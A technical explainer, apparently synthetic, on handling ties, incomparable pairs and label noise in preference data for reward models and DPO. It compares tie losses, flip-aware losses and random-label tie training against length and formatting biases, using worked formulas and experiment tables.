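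For datasets with one label per pair, the cheapest way to estimate confidence is to use the reward models. Wang and colleagues at Fudan University trained ten on Anthropic's data, each in a different random order, then averaged each pair's margin across the models. About a quarter of the averages were negative, meaning that the models on average scored the recorded loser higher. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 16.4% of the 500 test pairs with the lowest averages, 54.4% of pairs with averages near 0, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages.

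Wang and colleagues found that the ten models disagreed more about pairs at either extreme of the average margin than about pairs without a winner. For two clarifying questions about a running routine, the average margin was close to 0 and the standard deviation was 0.22. For a request for a singer's home address, where one response refused and the other complied, the average margin was 9.16 and the standard deviation was 0.99. The low standard deviation for the running pair reflects agreement that the responses were close. A developer who treated low disagreement as confidence in the winner would therefore be more confident about the running pair than the address pair, even though only the address pair had a clear winner.

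### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Robust DPO needs one error rate for the whole dataset. The flipping-aware loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate rate ε for each pair, and uses

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + ε(1 − σ(m))]

A small logistic model predicts ε from the responses' lengths, how predictable their wording is to the chatbot, and the chatbot's implicit rewards for them. After a warm-up period, training alternates between this model and the chatbot.

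With ε = 0.4, the passport label pushes the margin up with strength 0.10 at a margin of 0, the same as a weight of 0.2 or a soft label of 0.6. As the margin grows, the push shrinks but never reverses, as with a weight. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 training pushes towards the recorded loser.

To test the loss, the researchers swapped labels using a rule based on features of the pair. The table gives the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter chatbot's implied rewards on clean pairs from UltraFeedback.

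| Training loss | No added swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Flipping-aware | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

The flipping-aware loss almost eliminated the damage, and it did similarly well with Llama and Mistral models of seven to eight billion parameters. However, the simulation suits it unusually well, because the loss detects swaps with the same kind of logistic model that generated them. The researchers had also removed pairs with close scores before swapping labels, which would have removed many pairs without a winner. In the run without added swaps, which kept the close pairs, the chatbot trained with the flipping-aware loss beat its starting model in 66.9% of comparisons, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

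This loss would probably make shared tie-breaking hard to distinguish from label noise. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of incomparable pairs. This could be because longer responses have a 70% chance of winning, but the loss can also fit the labels as if the longer response were always better and 30% of the labels were flipped. The features can't rule out the second explanation, because they include how much the lengths differ but not whether the longer response won.

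### When annotators share a tie-breaker

In the earlier example dataset, 30% of pairs are incomparable and the longer response wins 70% of those. The small-margin formula gives the weight on length as a fraction of the weight on quality.

| Remedy | Length weight ÷ quality weight |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary labels | 0.17 |
| Label smoothing at 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Robust correction at 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Soft labels equal to vote shares | 0.17 |
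| Weight of 0.2 on incomparable pairs only | 0.05 |
| Soft label of 0.6 on incomparable pairs only | 0.03 |

Smoothing and the robust correction rescale both weights by the same factor, so length keeps its relative influence. Training on vote shares reproduces the annotators' habit exactly. If 70% of annotators pick the longer response, a reward model trained on a soft label of 0.7 learns a margin of 0.85 in favour of that response. The correct margin is 0, though 0.85 is closer to it than the 1.29 that majority votes of three would produce.

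Some remedies strengthen the reward model's preference for longer responses. On the same incomparable pairs, the robust correction at 0.1 treats a 70% share for the longer response as 75%, which raises the margin to 1.10. Using an offset of 1 instead raises the margin to 1.43 if annotators rate these choices as firm preferences, or if a language model that also favors length picks the same response every time.

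The last two rows of the table show that weights and soft labels can both work if the developer knows which pairs are incomparable. Annotators' own ratings could supply this information if annotators are candid, but the reward model's confidence could not. Suppose a model has learned to give the longer response a 70% chance of winning, and the developer weights each pair by the probability the model assigns to the recorded winner. Pairs that the longer response won get a weight of 0.7, and the others get 0.3. Retraining on the weighted pairs doubles the longer response's reward margin from 0.85 to 1.69, and each further round adds another 0.85.

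Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use the model differently, by testing whether its preference depends on presentation. Before training, they rewrite each winning response with simple rules that remove formatting, padding or stock phrases but keep the content. During training, they measure how far each rewrite moves the margin, and add a penalty if the rewritten response would lose. This gives a sensitivity s, and the pair's weight is

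max(0.1, 1 − s)

If the passport label is B and removing B's bulleted list lowers its lead by 0.6, the pair gets a weight of 0.4. The weight would be the same even if the annotators were unanimous, so the method can detect a shared tie-breaker that can't be found by measuring agreement.

For reward models trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0% with four billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% with eight billion. On RewardBench 2, the gains were 2.6 and 0.1 points, respectively.

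Updating the weights throughout training raised the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score from 69.0% with the ordinary loss to 73.1%, while fixing them before training lowered it to 66.4%. Liu and colleagues explain that an untrained model hasn't yet learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivity is little help in predicting which pairs will teach them.

Updating the weights also limits how far they can correct a habit. Suppose that annotators pick the response with a list in 70% of incomparable pairs, that rewriting removes the list completely, and that rewriting a plain response changes nothing. As the model's bonus for lists, b, shrinks, so does the sensitivity, and the weights return towards 1. The bonus settles where 0.7(1 − b) = 0.3e^b, at about 0.38, compared with 0.85 without the weights. The method more than halves the bonus here, but a chatbot optimised against the reward model would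 still learn to add lists.

The method also relies on rules that remove the right feature without changing the content. This is feasible for bullet points but much harder for length when the extra words add information. If no rewrite passes the validity checks, the pair keeps its full weight. The method rewrites only winning responses, so it does not examine lists in losing ones.

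## Letting annotators report a tie and training on it

A developer can remove the forced choice by adding a tie button. An annotator who finds neither passport answer better can then report a tie instead of picking B for its bulleted list. The developer still has to decide what the reward model should learn from a tie.

### Three ways to put a tie into the loss

The simplest way to train on a tie is to give each response a target of one half, as Christiano and colleagues did. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) extend this to scales with more levels in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. With five buttons, "slightly better" could become a target of 0.75. They suggest telling annotators that this label means 75% of people would prefer the response. However, this asks annotators to predict how other people would vote. Someone who firmly prefers one response but expects others to split evenly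 would report a tie, so disputed pairs would get the same label as equally good ones.

The theory behind their method depends on one assumption, that the labels for a pair average out to the true probability that people prefer the first response. Any two labelling scales that satisfy this assumption have the same expected loss. If annotators choose at random between the two responses in the passport pair, their forced labels average 0.5, just as tie labels would. A tie button then only reduces noise, which still helps when data is limited. If 70% of annotators pick the longer answer instead, the forced labels average 0.7 in its favour, and the tie button changes what the reward model learns.

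The second option uses Rao and Kupper's formula to give ties their own probability. If α is log θ, the loss for a win is −log σ(m − α), the ordinary loss with a fixed offset, and the loss for a tie is −log P(tie). The model gives a response a better than even chance of winning only if it leads by more than α.

Davidson proposed the third option in 1970:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m) + 2νe^(−m/2))

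P(tie) = 2νe^(−m/2) / (1 + e^(−m) + 2νe^(−m/2))

A larger ν makes ties more common but leaves the odds of A winning rather than B at e^m, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so a developer who discarded the ties would still learn the right margins. In Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 5, by contrast, discarding ties inflates a true margin of 1 to 1.64. The harm from discarding ties therefore depends on which formula describes annotators better.

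Chen and colleagues built both formulas into DPO, setting θ = 3 and ν = 1 so that equally good responses tie half the time. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the margin. A negative number means that training lowers the margin.

| Loss | Tie, margin of 1 | Tie, margin of 3 | Win for A, margin of 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target of one half | −0.23 | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | −0.37 | −0.85 | 0.75 |
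| Davidson, ν = 1 | −0.12 | −0.32 | 0.50 |

All three pull tied responses towards equal scores. Rao and Kupper's formula is the strongest both at this and at separating winners from losers.

Liu, Pan and colleagues object that this formula adds a threshold to tune and predicts something RLHF never uses, since the chatbot's training needs only the scores. A five-level version would need even more thresholds. The half-and-half target has neither problem, so it is a sensible default.

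### Reported ties against coin flips

Liu, Pan and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates random tie-breaking unusually well. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to assign a preference probability to each of about 77,000 pairs in a Skywork dataset, then drew both three-level and binary labels from these probabilities. If the probability for A was 0.8, the three-level label was a win for A 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, while the binary label was a win for A 80% of the time and for B 20% of the time. Settling each tie with a fair coin would turn the three-level labels into the binary ones.

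The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench of two small reward models trained on each kind of label, averaged over five runs.

| Training labels | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A winner for every pair | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Allowing ties added about 3.5 points, at least two thirds of what the exact probabilities added. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the gain was at most 0.3 points. The researchers had also scaled the probabilities so that about half the labels would be ties, and a dataset with fewer ties would probably benefit less. Because they broke ties with a random number generator, the experiment doesn't cover annotators who share a rule for breaking them.

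### Does adding ties improve the model?

In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the dataset at 32,768 pairs and varied the mix of ties and clear wins. When ties made up 0% to 75% of the pairs, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 75.5% and 77.5% for Llama and between 82.4% and 84.9% for Gemma, with no steady trend. When every pair was a tie, both models did slightly worse than chance, which is expected because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

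Ties had a much larger effect on confidence. The researchers measured each model's loss against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities. A model that gave both responses in every pair even odds would score 0.69. Gemma scored 6.48 after training without ties and 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were ties. In the tie-free data, the winner was always the response that the larger model had scored higher, so nothing stopped the margins from growing. Llama's loss also fell, from 1.04 to 0.33, but the second figure is hard to interpret. In the first experiment, a Llama model trained on the exact probabilities scored 0.57, and no model should beat that by so much on the same measure.

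Chen and colleagues found a similar effect on margins in translation. Their tied pairs were translations with nearly the same automatic quality score. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the margin on held-out pairs at β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties treated as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
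| Rao-Kupper loss | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson loss | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

Average margins on tied pairs are near zero in every row, but after training on clear pairs alone, individual ties had margins as large as those of clear pairs. Treating ties as wins shrank all the margins and made ties easier to recognise by margin size. Chen and colleagues used Rao and Kupper's formula to classify held-out pairs by margin. Training on clear pairs alone gave 33% accuracy on ties and 87% on clear pairs, treating ties as wins gave 62% and 72%, and the Rao-Kupper loss gave 72% and 75%. Both tie losses also made margins on ties much narrower than margins on clear pairs.

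Models trained with either tie loss translated and summarised about as well as the best models trained on clear pairs, and they stayed closer to their starting point.

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) report larger benefits for chatbots. They also use Rao and Kupper's formula, with α = 0.5 in the main experiments. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same overall score. The table shows results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo scores the chatbot's answers in conversation.

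| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but ties can't explain all of its advantage. Its largest advantage for Mistral came with no ties in the data, when the method amounts to DPO with a fixed offset. Replacing wins with ties made Mistral steadily worse under both methods. Llama 3 did best with 20% ties, so the best share of ties seems to vary by model.

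Guo and colleagues also used ties reported by people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. When 17% of the training pairs were ties, TODO's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. This is the most relevant result for labelling projects, but it depends on the threshold, α. Ties raised TODO's accuracy by 1.7 points with α = 0.1 but by only 0.3 points with α = 0.5, and they lowered accuracy by 0.9 points with α = 0.8. Some training runs with an α of 0.8 or more diverged, which supports the complaint about having an extra number to tune.

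### A win for not training on ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human tie labels, so they used ties that two language models had found in Anthropic's data. Because there were so few, they built smaller datasets with chosen shares of ties and trained Pythia-2.8B on each, once with ordinary DPO and once with a Rao-Kupper loss at θ = 5. One of the two language models labelled the ties, and the other judged the chatbots' responses. The chatbot trained with the Rao-Kupper loss won more often as the share of ties rose, and won by a wide margin when the data contained only ties.

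That last result is less impressive than it looks. DPO measures a chatbot's margins relative to its starting point, so every margin is 0 when training begins. Guo and colleagues note that a tie label causes no update at a margin of 0, so a chatbot trained only on ties should stay as it was. The chatbot beat ordinary DPO because training on these ties as if they were wins was worse than not training at all. This is useful evidence that labeling ties as wins can do harm, but a developer could have avoided that by discarding the ties.

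*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) makes the boldest claim for tie options, reporting that small AI labellers that could declare ties produced better-aligned chatbots than larger AI models or human experts who had to choose. It concludes that letting labellers declare a tie when they can't tell responses apart matters more than using more capable labellers. Establishing this would require giving the stronger labellers a tie option too, since they might improve just as much.

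The paper also sorts ties into "Both-Good" and "Both-Bad". A reward model can't learn this distinction from a tie label, because the margin should be 0 in both cases, but the distinction matters for a chatbot that might write either response. The passport pair doesn't clearly belong in either group.

### Why ties suit equal pairs better

A tie label fits an equal pair exactly, because the two scores should be the same, but it fits an incomparable pair less well. In the small-improvement test, annotators prefer A+, the passport answer with its typo corrected, to the original answer A, but find neither better than B. If a tie is the only alternative to picking a winner, they will report a win for A+ over A and a tie between each of them and B.

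With half-and-half targets, the two ties require all three scores to be equal, while the win requires A+ to score higher than A. Given equal numbers of each label, the loss is lowest when A+ scores 1.51 higher than A and B is halfway between them. The model then predicts that A+ beats B, a pair that annotators called a tie, 68% of the time. It also predicts that A+ beats A only 82% of the time, although annotators always preferred A+.

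Rao and Kupper's formula seems more promising because it allows responses with different scores to tie, but scores that make B usually tie with both versions of A can also make A+ usually tie with A. Suppose θ is 5 and the scores of A, B and A+ are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The model reasonably predicts a tie in 66% of comparisons between B and either version of A, but it also predicts that A+ ties with A 65% of the time and beats it only 23% of the time. Raising B's score to 1.9 and A+'s to 3.8 makes A+ beat A 90% of the time, but A+ then also beats B 57% of the time.

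A much larger threshold can fit these three responses. With α = 6.6 and scores of 0, 4.4 and 8.8, A+ beats A 90% of the time and ties with B 90% of the time. This solution fails once someone corrects a typo in B as well. Call the result B+, and suppose that it clearly beats B but ties with A. For both corrections to win more often than not, the model needs

r(A+) − r(A) > α and r(B+) − r(B) > α

For neither corrected answer to beat the other original more often than not, it needs

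r(A+) − r(B) ≤ α and r(B+) − r(A) ≤ α

Adding the first two inequalities shows that r(A+) + r(B+) − r(A) − r(B) is greater than 2α, while adding the other two shows that it is at most 2α, so no set of scores can satisfy all four, whatever the threshold. Davidson's formula has the same limitation, as does any formula in which the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores and rises with it.

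A threshold that varied with the pair could fit all of these labels. It would be low for A and A+, which share nearly every word, and high for A and B, which fail in different ways. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses in these experiments use the same threshold for every pair.

A tie is still a much better label for the passport pair than an arbitrary winner, since it keeps the margin between the two scores small and so does little to push the chatbot toward bulleted lists. But ties between very different responses can make it harder for the reward model to detect small improvements to either one. It is hard to know how serious this problem is, because most ties in the experiments were between responses with nearly the same score. UltraFeedback's ties may be a partial exception, because GPT-4's overall score combines helpfulness, truthfulness and other qualities, so two responses with different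 strengths can get the same score.

### Will annotators overuse the tie button?

The main objection to a tie button is that annotators may press it to avoid thinking. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA left it out of HelpSteer2-Preference for this reason, following Anthropic and Meta. They still discarded the 22% of pairs whose labels averaged to 0.

People often choose a tie when they can. Guo and colleagues count ties in 29.4% of a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, while GPT-4 gave both responses the same overall score in 17.0% of UltraFeedback pairs. The higher rate among people could be due to laziness, or to how often two chatbots give equally useful answers. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a user asked for the height of Mount Everest. One chatbot gave it in a sentence, and the other gave the same height in a paragraph that also covered the mountain's location and the origin of its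 name. The user saw no obvious difference. If the website had required a winner, the user would have had little basis for choosing except length and extra detail.

The harm from overusing the tie button depends on what the same annotators would do without it. Take a decisive pair on which 85% of careful annotators choose the better response, and suppose that 30% of annotators don't read it. If the careless ones report ties, the average target is 0.745 and the best margin falls from 1.73 to 1.07. If they have no tie button and flip coins instead, the average is the same, so the button does no extra damage. The developer can also restore the margin by discarding the ties, which isn't possible with coin flips. If the careless annotators would otherwise pick the longer response, the tie button is better still.

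Withholding the tie button helps only if it makes annotators read more carefully. The small-margin formula gives a rough estimate of how much more carefully. The next table uses the earlier dataset, in which 30% of pairs are incomparable and undecided annotators pick the longer response 70% of the time. A tie counts as a target of one half.

| Labelling | Length weight | Quality weight | Length ÷ quality |
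| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tie button | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| No tie button, and the better response wins 90% of decisive pairs instead of 85% | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Tie button, and every undecided annotator uses it | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Tie button, and half of them use it | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| The same, with careless ties for 20% of labels on decisive pairs | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Even if annotators misuse the tie button substantially, length influences the reward model less than it does under a forced choice that makes them noticeably more accurate. If undecided annotators choose at random when forced to pick, however, the length weight is 0 in every row, and the extra care from forcing a choice could help more than the reduction in noise from allowing ties.

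*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that when a developer can label only some pairs, it is generally better to label those with small margins than those with large margins or a random selection. But a small margin may only mean that the model hasn't yet learned which response is better, and an annotator who is allowed to report a tie can still pick the better one. When annotators themselves call a pair close, a forced winner seems to be much less useful. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with only about 55% of the winners that annotators had marked as negligibly better or unsure.

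A developer worried that annotators overuse the tie option could mix in pairs with a planted error and check how often each annotator calls them ties. The developer could also ask two questions, a procedure Liu, Ge and Zhu describe as part of their theory. Annotators first choose between A, B and a tie, and those who report a tie must then name a winner anyway, so reporting a tie would no longer save effort. The developer could train on the first answer and use the second to measure whether annotators break ties at random or by a shared rule.

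## Using randomly labelled ties to weaken length and style preferences

Moya and colleagues recommend deliberately adding randomly labelled pairs to the training data, although most of the experiments with random labels found that they made models worse. In this method, which they call tie training, the developer builds pairs of equally good responses that differ in a feature that shouldn't matter, then picks the preferred response in each pair at random. In their experiments, models trained on both these and ordinary pairs relied less on such features.

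The two findings are compatible because swapping the label on a decisive pair destroys information about which response is better, while an equal pair contains no such information. For example, a developer could write the steps of one passport answer both as a paragraph and as a bulleted list. Any reward margin between the two versions comes from the formatting.

### How a coin flip shrinks a bonus

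Suppose a reward model gives lists a bonus of 1.39, which it would learn from incomparable pairs if lists won 80% of them. Its margin on the two versions of the passport answer is then 1.39 in favour of the list. The loss is 0.22 if the list wins the coin toss and 1.61 if the paragraph does, which averages 0.92. Without the bonus, the loss would be 0.69 either way, so training on many such pairs shrinks the bonus.

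Random labels on a tied pair have the same average effect as two opposite labels on any pair: they pull the scores together in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is the margin between them. When the two responses have identical content and only one is formatted as a list, the model can reduce the margin only by changing how it scores the list, not how it scores accuracy or completeness.

Adding randomly labelled pairs shrinks the bonus but doesn't remove it while the original labels remain in the data. If the developer adds as many randomly labelled pairs as there were incomparable ones, lists win 65% of the combined set and the bonus falls to 0.62. Adding three times as many lowers it to 0.30.

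Setting the target to one half, or including each pair twice with opposite winners, would have the same average effect as labelling ties by coin flip. Both alternatives avoid a chance imbalance in the labels and prevent a flexible model from memorising arbitrary winners. Moya and colleagues use coin flips because the pairs can then go into the standard DPO loss like any others.

### What Theorem 6.2 guarantees

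Randomly labelled ties add to the average squared difference in length, which is in the denominator of the formula for length's weight in Theorem 4.1. They don't contribute to the mean bias or the correlation with quality that give length this weight.

Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data and 1 − α the share of ties. Write S for the average squared length difference in ordinary pairs and T for the same average in ties. If length is unrelated to quality, adding the ties multiplies the length weight by

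αS / (αS + (1 − α)T)

and leaves the quality weight unchanged. A correlation between length and quality would make the length weight shrink further.

| Share of ties | Length weight left if T = S | Length weight left if T = 5S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 30% | 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

Ties with a large contrast in length are therefore much more effective than ties with a small one. Moya and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with five quality features and five irrelevant ones, and the measured weights followed it closely when margins were small. Pairs that differed slightly in quality also worked, as long as they differed much more in the irrelevant features.

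Theorem 6.2 covers the general case, assuming small margins and a further technical condition. It proves that ties can't increase the overall size of the irrelevant weights, measured relative to how much those features vary in the training data. It also limits the damage if the features stop predicting the winner after training. With one irrelevant feature, ties can't increase the damage. With several, the damage can't exceed the original model's worst case, but a particular change could still do more harm than it would have without ties.

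### Networks and hotel recommendations

The simple formula doesn't apply to neural networks, so Moya and colleagues tested whether ties help them too. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the accuracy of their small scoring network under a reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70%. This benefit appeared only with larger datasets.

The hotel experiment used a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO. In 30% of the pairs, the two hotels had nearly equal value, making them ties. In the high-contrast ties, one hotel had the most attractive setting on every irrelevant attribute, such as a large lobby and a new building, and the other had the least attractive. In the low-contrast ties, those attributes followed the small difference in value. The table gives accuracy when the irrelevant attributes predict value as they did in training, when they don't predict it, and when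 the relationship is reversed.

| Training data | As in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

The ties were additional data, so longer training could explain some of the improvement, though not easily the gap between the last two rows.

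With the high-contrast ties, accuracy was lower when the correlation was removed than when it was reversed. This is odd because a model that ignored the attributes would do equally well on both. It may have happened because all the attributes changed together in those ties. The model could then offset a penalty for a new building with a bonus for a large lobby, leaving a margin of 0 on every tie, but the errors would reappear when the attributes varied separately. If so, a developer should vary length, lists and bold text independently when building ties.

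Relatively few ties were enough to improve accuracy when the correlation was reversed. In a separate set of five runs, this accuracy was 64.1% with no ties, rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10% of the data, and reached 86.4% when they made up half.

### Choosing the most useful ties

A reward model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on ordinary pairs first and use its scores to select ties. They create the ties by changing only the irrelevant features of winning responses, and keep those with the largest score differences in either direction. They then train a new model from scratch on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

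Their theory predicts that the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to

m × tanh(m/2)

A tie with a margin of 2 should therefore help about twelve times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. A larger margin produces a stronger correction and also suggests that the two responses differ in the features the model relies on most. The formula assumes that irrelevant features vary in the same pattern among the ties as among ordinary pairs, and that so few ties are added that their effects don't interact.

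They tested the method on a new version of the hotel task and on a safety task. In the safety task, the winner was always the safe response, which usually contained more blue diamond emojis than the unsafe one. The ties paired a safe response with the same text without emojis. Each model was a Llama of the same size as before and had 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 possible ties. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

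| Task and test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Without ties, the hotel model scored only 30.5% with the correlation reversed and 73.4% with it removed. Choosing ties by margin gave most of the benefit of using the whole pool on hotels, but a smaller share on emojis. Results with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model were in the same direction, although they come from a single run.

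To test whether a model had stopped using a feature, Moya and colleagues measured its average squared margin on new ties, which should be close to 0. High accuracy with the correlation reversed wasn't enough evidence, because a model that had learned to penalize emojis would also do well. For hotels, the average squared margin fell from 27.4 without ties to 5.1 with 500 random ties and 1.4 with the selected ones.

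This check exposed a problem with correcting an existing model. Further training of the original hotel model on the ordinary pairs and all 2,000 ties raised its accuracy with the correlation removed to 86.9%, but also raised its average squared margin on new ties to 32.8. A model trained from scratch on the same data had an average squared margin of 0.48. Judged by accuracy alone, both models would have appeared to improve.

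### Labelling ties against the bias

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, used style-only pairs that they already had in their data. They wanted a chatbot to make better use of facts it had learned from a set of documents, so they built pairs with a reference answer as the winner and the chatbot's own answer as the loser. In one dataset, about two thirds of the chatbot's answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style, and ordinary DPO would teach the chatbot to avoid them.

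They used a language model to find the style-only pairs and reversed their labels so that the chatbot's own answer won. If p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). With 100 factual pairs and 200 style-only pairs, the weight is one half, and the reversed pairs exactly offset the factual pairs' effect on the preference for the reference style.

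This balance holds only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. Randomly labelled ties have the opposite pattern, since they do nothing at first and resist a style preference once it develops. To see the difference, let f be the margin that the factual pairs get from their content, and s the extra margin for the reference style. With 100 factual and 200 style-only pairs, s settles where

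σ(−s − f) = tanh(s/2) with random labels, and σ(−s − f) = σ(s) with reversed labels.

| Margin from content (f) | Style margin with random labels | Style margin with reversed labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −1 |

As the chatbot learns the facts, the factual pairs have less effect and the reversed pairs dominate, which creates a preference for the opposite style. Random labels leave some of the original preference but can't reverse it. Reversed labels therefore suit short training runs, and Yamamoto and Kawahara limited how far they trained.

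On QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the chatbot started at 56.2%. Ordinary DPO never raised this by more than 0.6 points, while reversing the labels raised it to an average of 58.6% over three runs. On AToKE, which asks about facts that change over time, ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while reversing the labels raised it to 98.2%.

These comparisons don't include random labels, so they can't show which method is better. It is also somewhat unclear how much reversing the labels contributed on QuALITY. The paper compares its best run with reversed labels, which reached 59.2%, with a run that discarded the style-only pairs and reached 55.8%, but the second run used twice the learning rate. At that higher rate, the method with reversed labels reached only 56.6%.

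### Relabelling natural incomparable pairs

In the hotel and emoji experiments, the researchers built the ties and chose the labels themselves. The passport answers differ in accuracy and completeness as well as formatting, and their label may reflect an annotator's habit. Replacing that label with a coin flip would remove any influence of the habit on the label.

To label incomparable pairs randomly, the developer needs to know which pairs are incomparable. An abstain or tie option could identify them, but disagreement between annotators who are forced to choose is a less reliable sign. Suppose three annotators label every pair in the earlier example dataset, where undecided annotators pick the longer response 70% of the time. With majority labels, the small-margin formula gives a length weight of 0.19 times the quality weight. If the developer instead flips a coin whenever the annotators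 disagree, this falls only to 0.16, because the unanimous labels on incomparable pairs remain and the coin overrides some correct majorities on decisive pairs.

Randomly labelled natural pairs are also less precise than constructed ones. Suppose a reward model scores responses on accuracy, completeness and length, which vary independently across the ordinary pairs. The next table shows what happens when ties make up 30% of the data, using the small-margin formula without the shared factor of 2.

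| Ties added | Accuracy weight | Completeness weight | Length weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.120 |
| Same content, different length | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.084 |
| Longer response is always more complete and less accurate | 0.485 | 0.315 | 0.135 |
| Longer response is more complete in half and more accurate in half | 0.454 | 0.346 | 0.084 |

If all the ties resemble the passport pair, random labels make the preference for length slightly stronger. The original model scores the accurate response higher, even though the longer one gets a bonus for length. Training on random labels pulls the two scores together, partly by increasing that bonus. Random labels reduce the length weight as intended only if the strengths and weaknesses of longer responses vary across the ties. Even then, they bring the weights on accuracy and completeness closer together, which the developer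 may not want.

Choosing natural ties by margin would be riskier still, because a large margin may mean that one response really is better and the annotators missed it. Ranking by margin would therefore tend to select the pairs they misjudged. Constructed ties don't have this problem, since a large margin can only come from an irrelevant feature.

The neutral pairs in *RRM* are another case that the theory doesn't cover. Moya and colleagues point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that *RRM* pairs two responses written for other prompts, which generally differ in content. The chatbots trained with these pairs still wrote shorter responses, so a method can work without meeting the theorem's conditions, but the theorem can't explain why it works.

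### When the evaluator is biased

Annotators can be wrong when they judge two responses equally good. A hurried annotator might prefer the passport answer that has a list and not notice that its fee is wrong, while a careful one would check the fee. If hurried annotators label the ordinary pairs and careful ones identify the ties, random labels on the ties will weaken the reward model's preference for features that sway only hurried annotators, but won't remove a bias that careful annotators share.

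Suppose careful annotators treat a confident tone as worth 0.3 points of quality. They will call two responses equal when the less confident one is 0.3 points higher in quality. Training on these ties pulls the two scores together, which moves the reward model towards adding 0.3 points for a confident tone. This would reduce the model's bias if it previously added 0.5 points, but increase the bias if it previously added 0.1.

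A developer might instead ask careful annotators to pick the slightly better response in each near-equal pair, since their choices could carry some information about quality. But this again forces a choice on the pairs where annotators are most likely to decide by length.

Rewriting a single response makes the evaluator's job easier. If a developer turns the list in answer B into a paragraph, both versions still have the wrong fee, so the evaluator doesn't have to weigh a wrong fee against a missing one. They only have to check that the formatting makes no difference to the user. But a list can make the steps easier to follow, and shortening an answer often removes something useful. Labelling such pairs at random would teach the model to ignore a real improvement.
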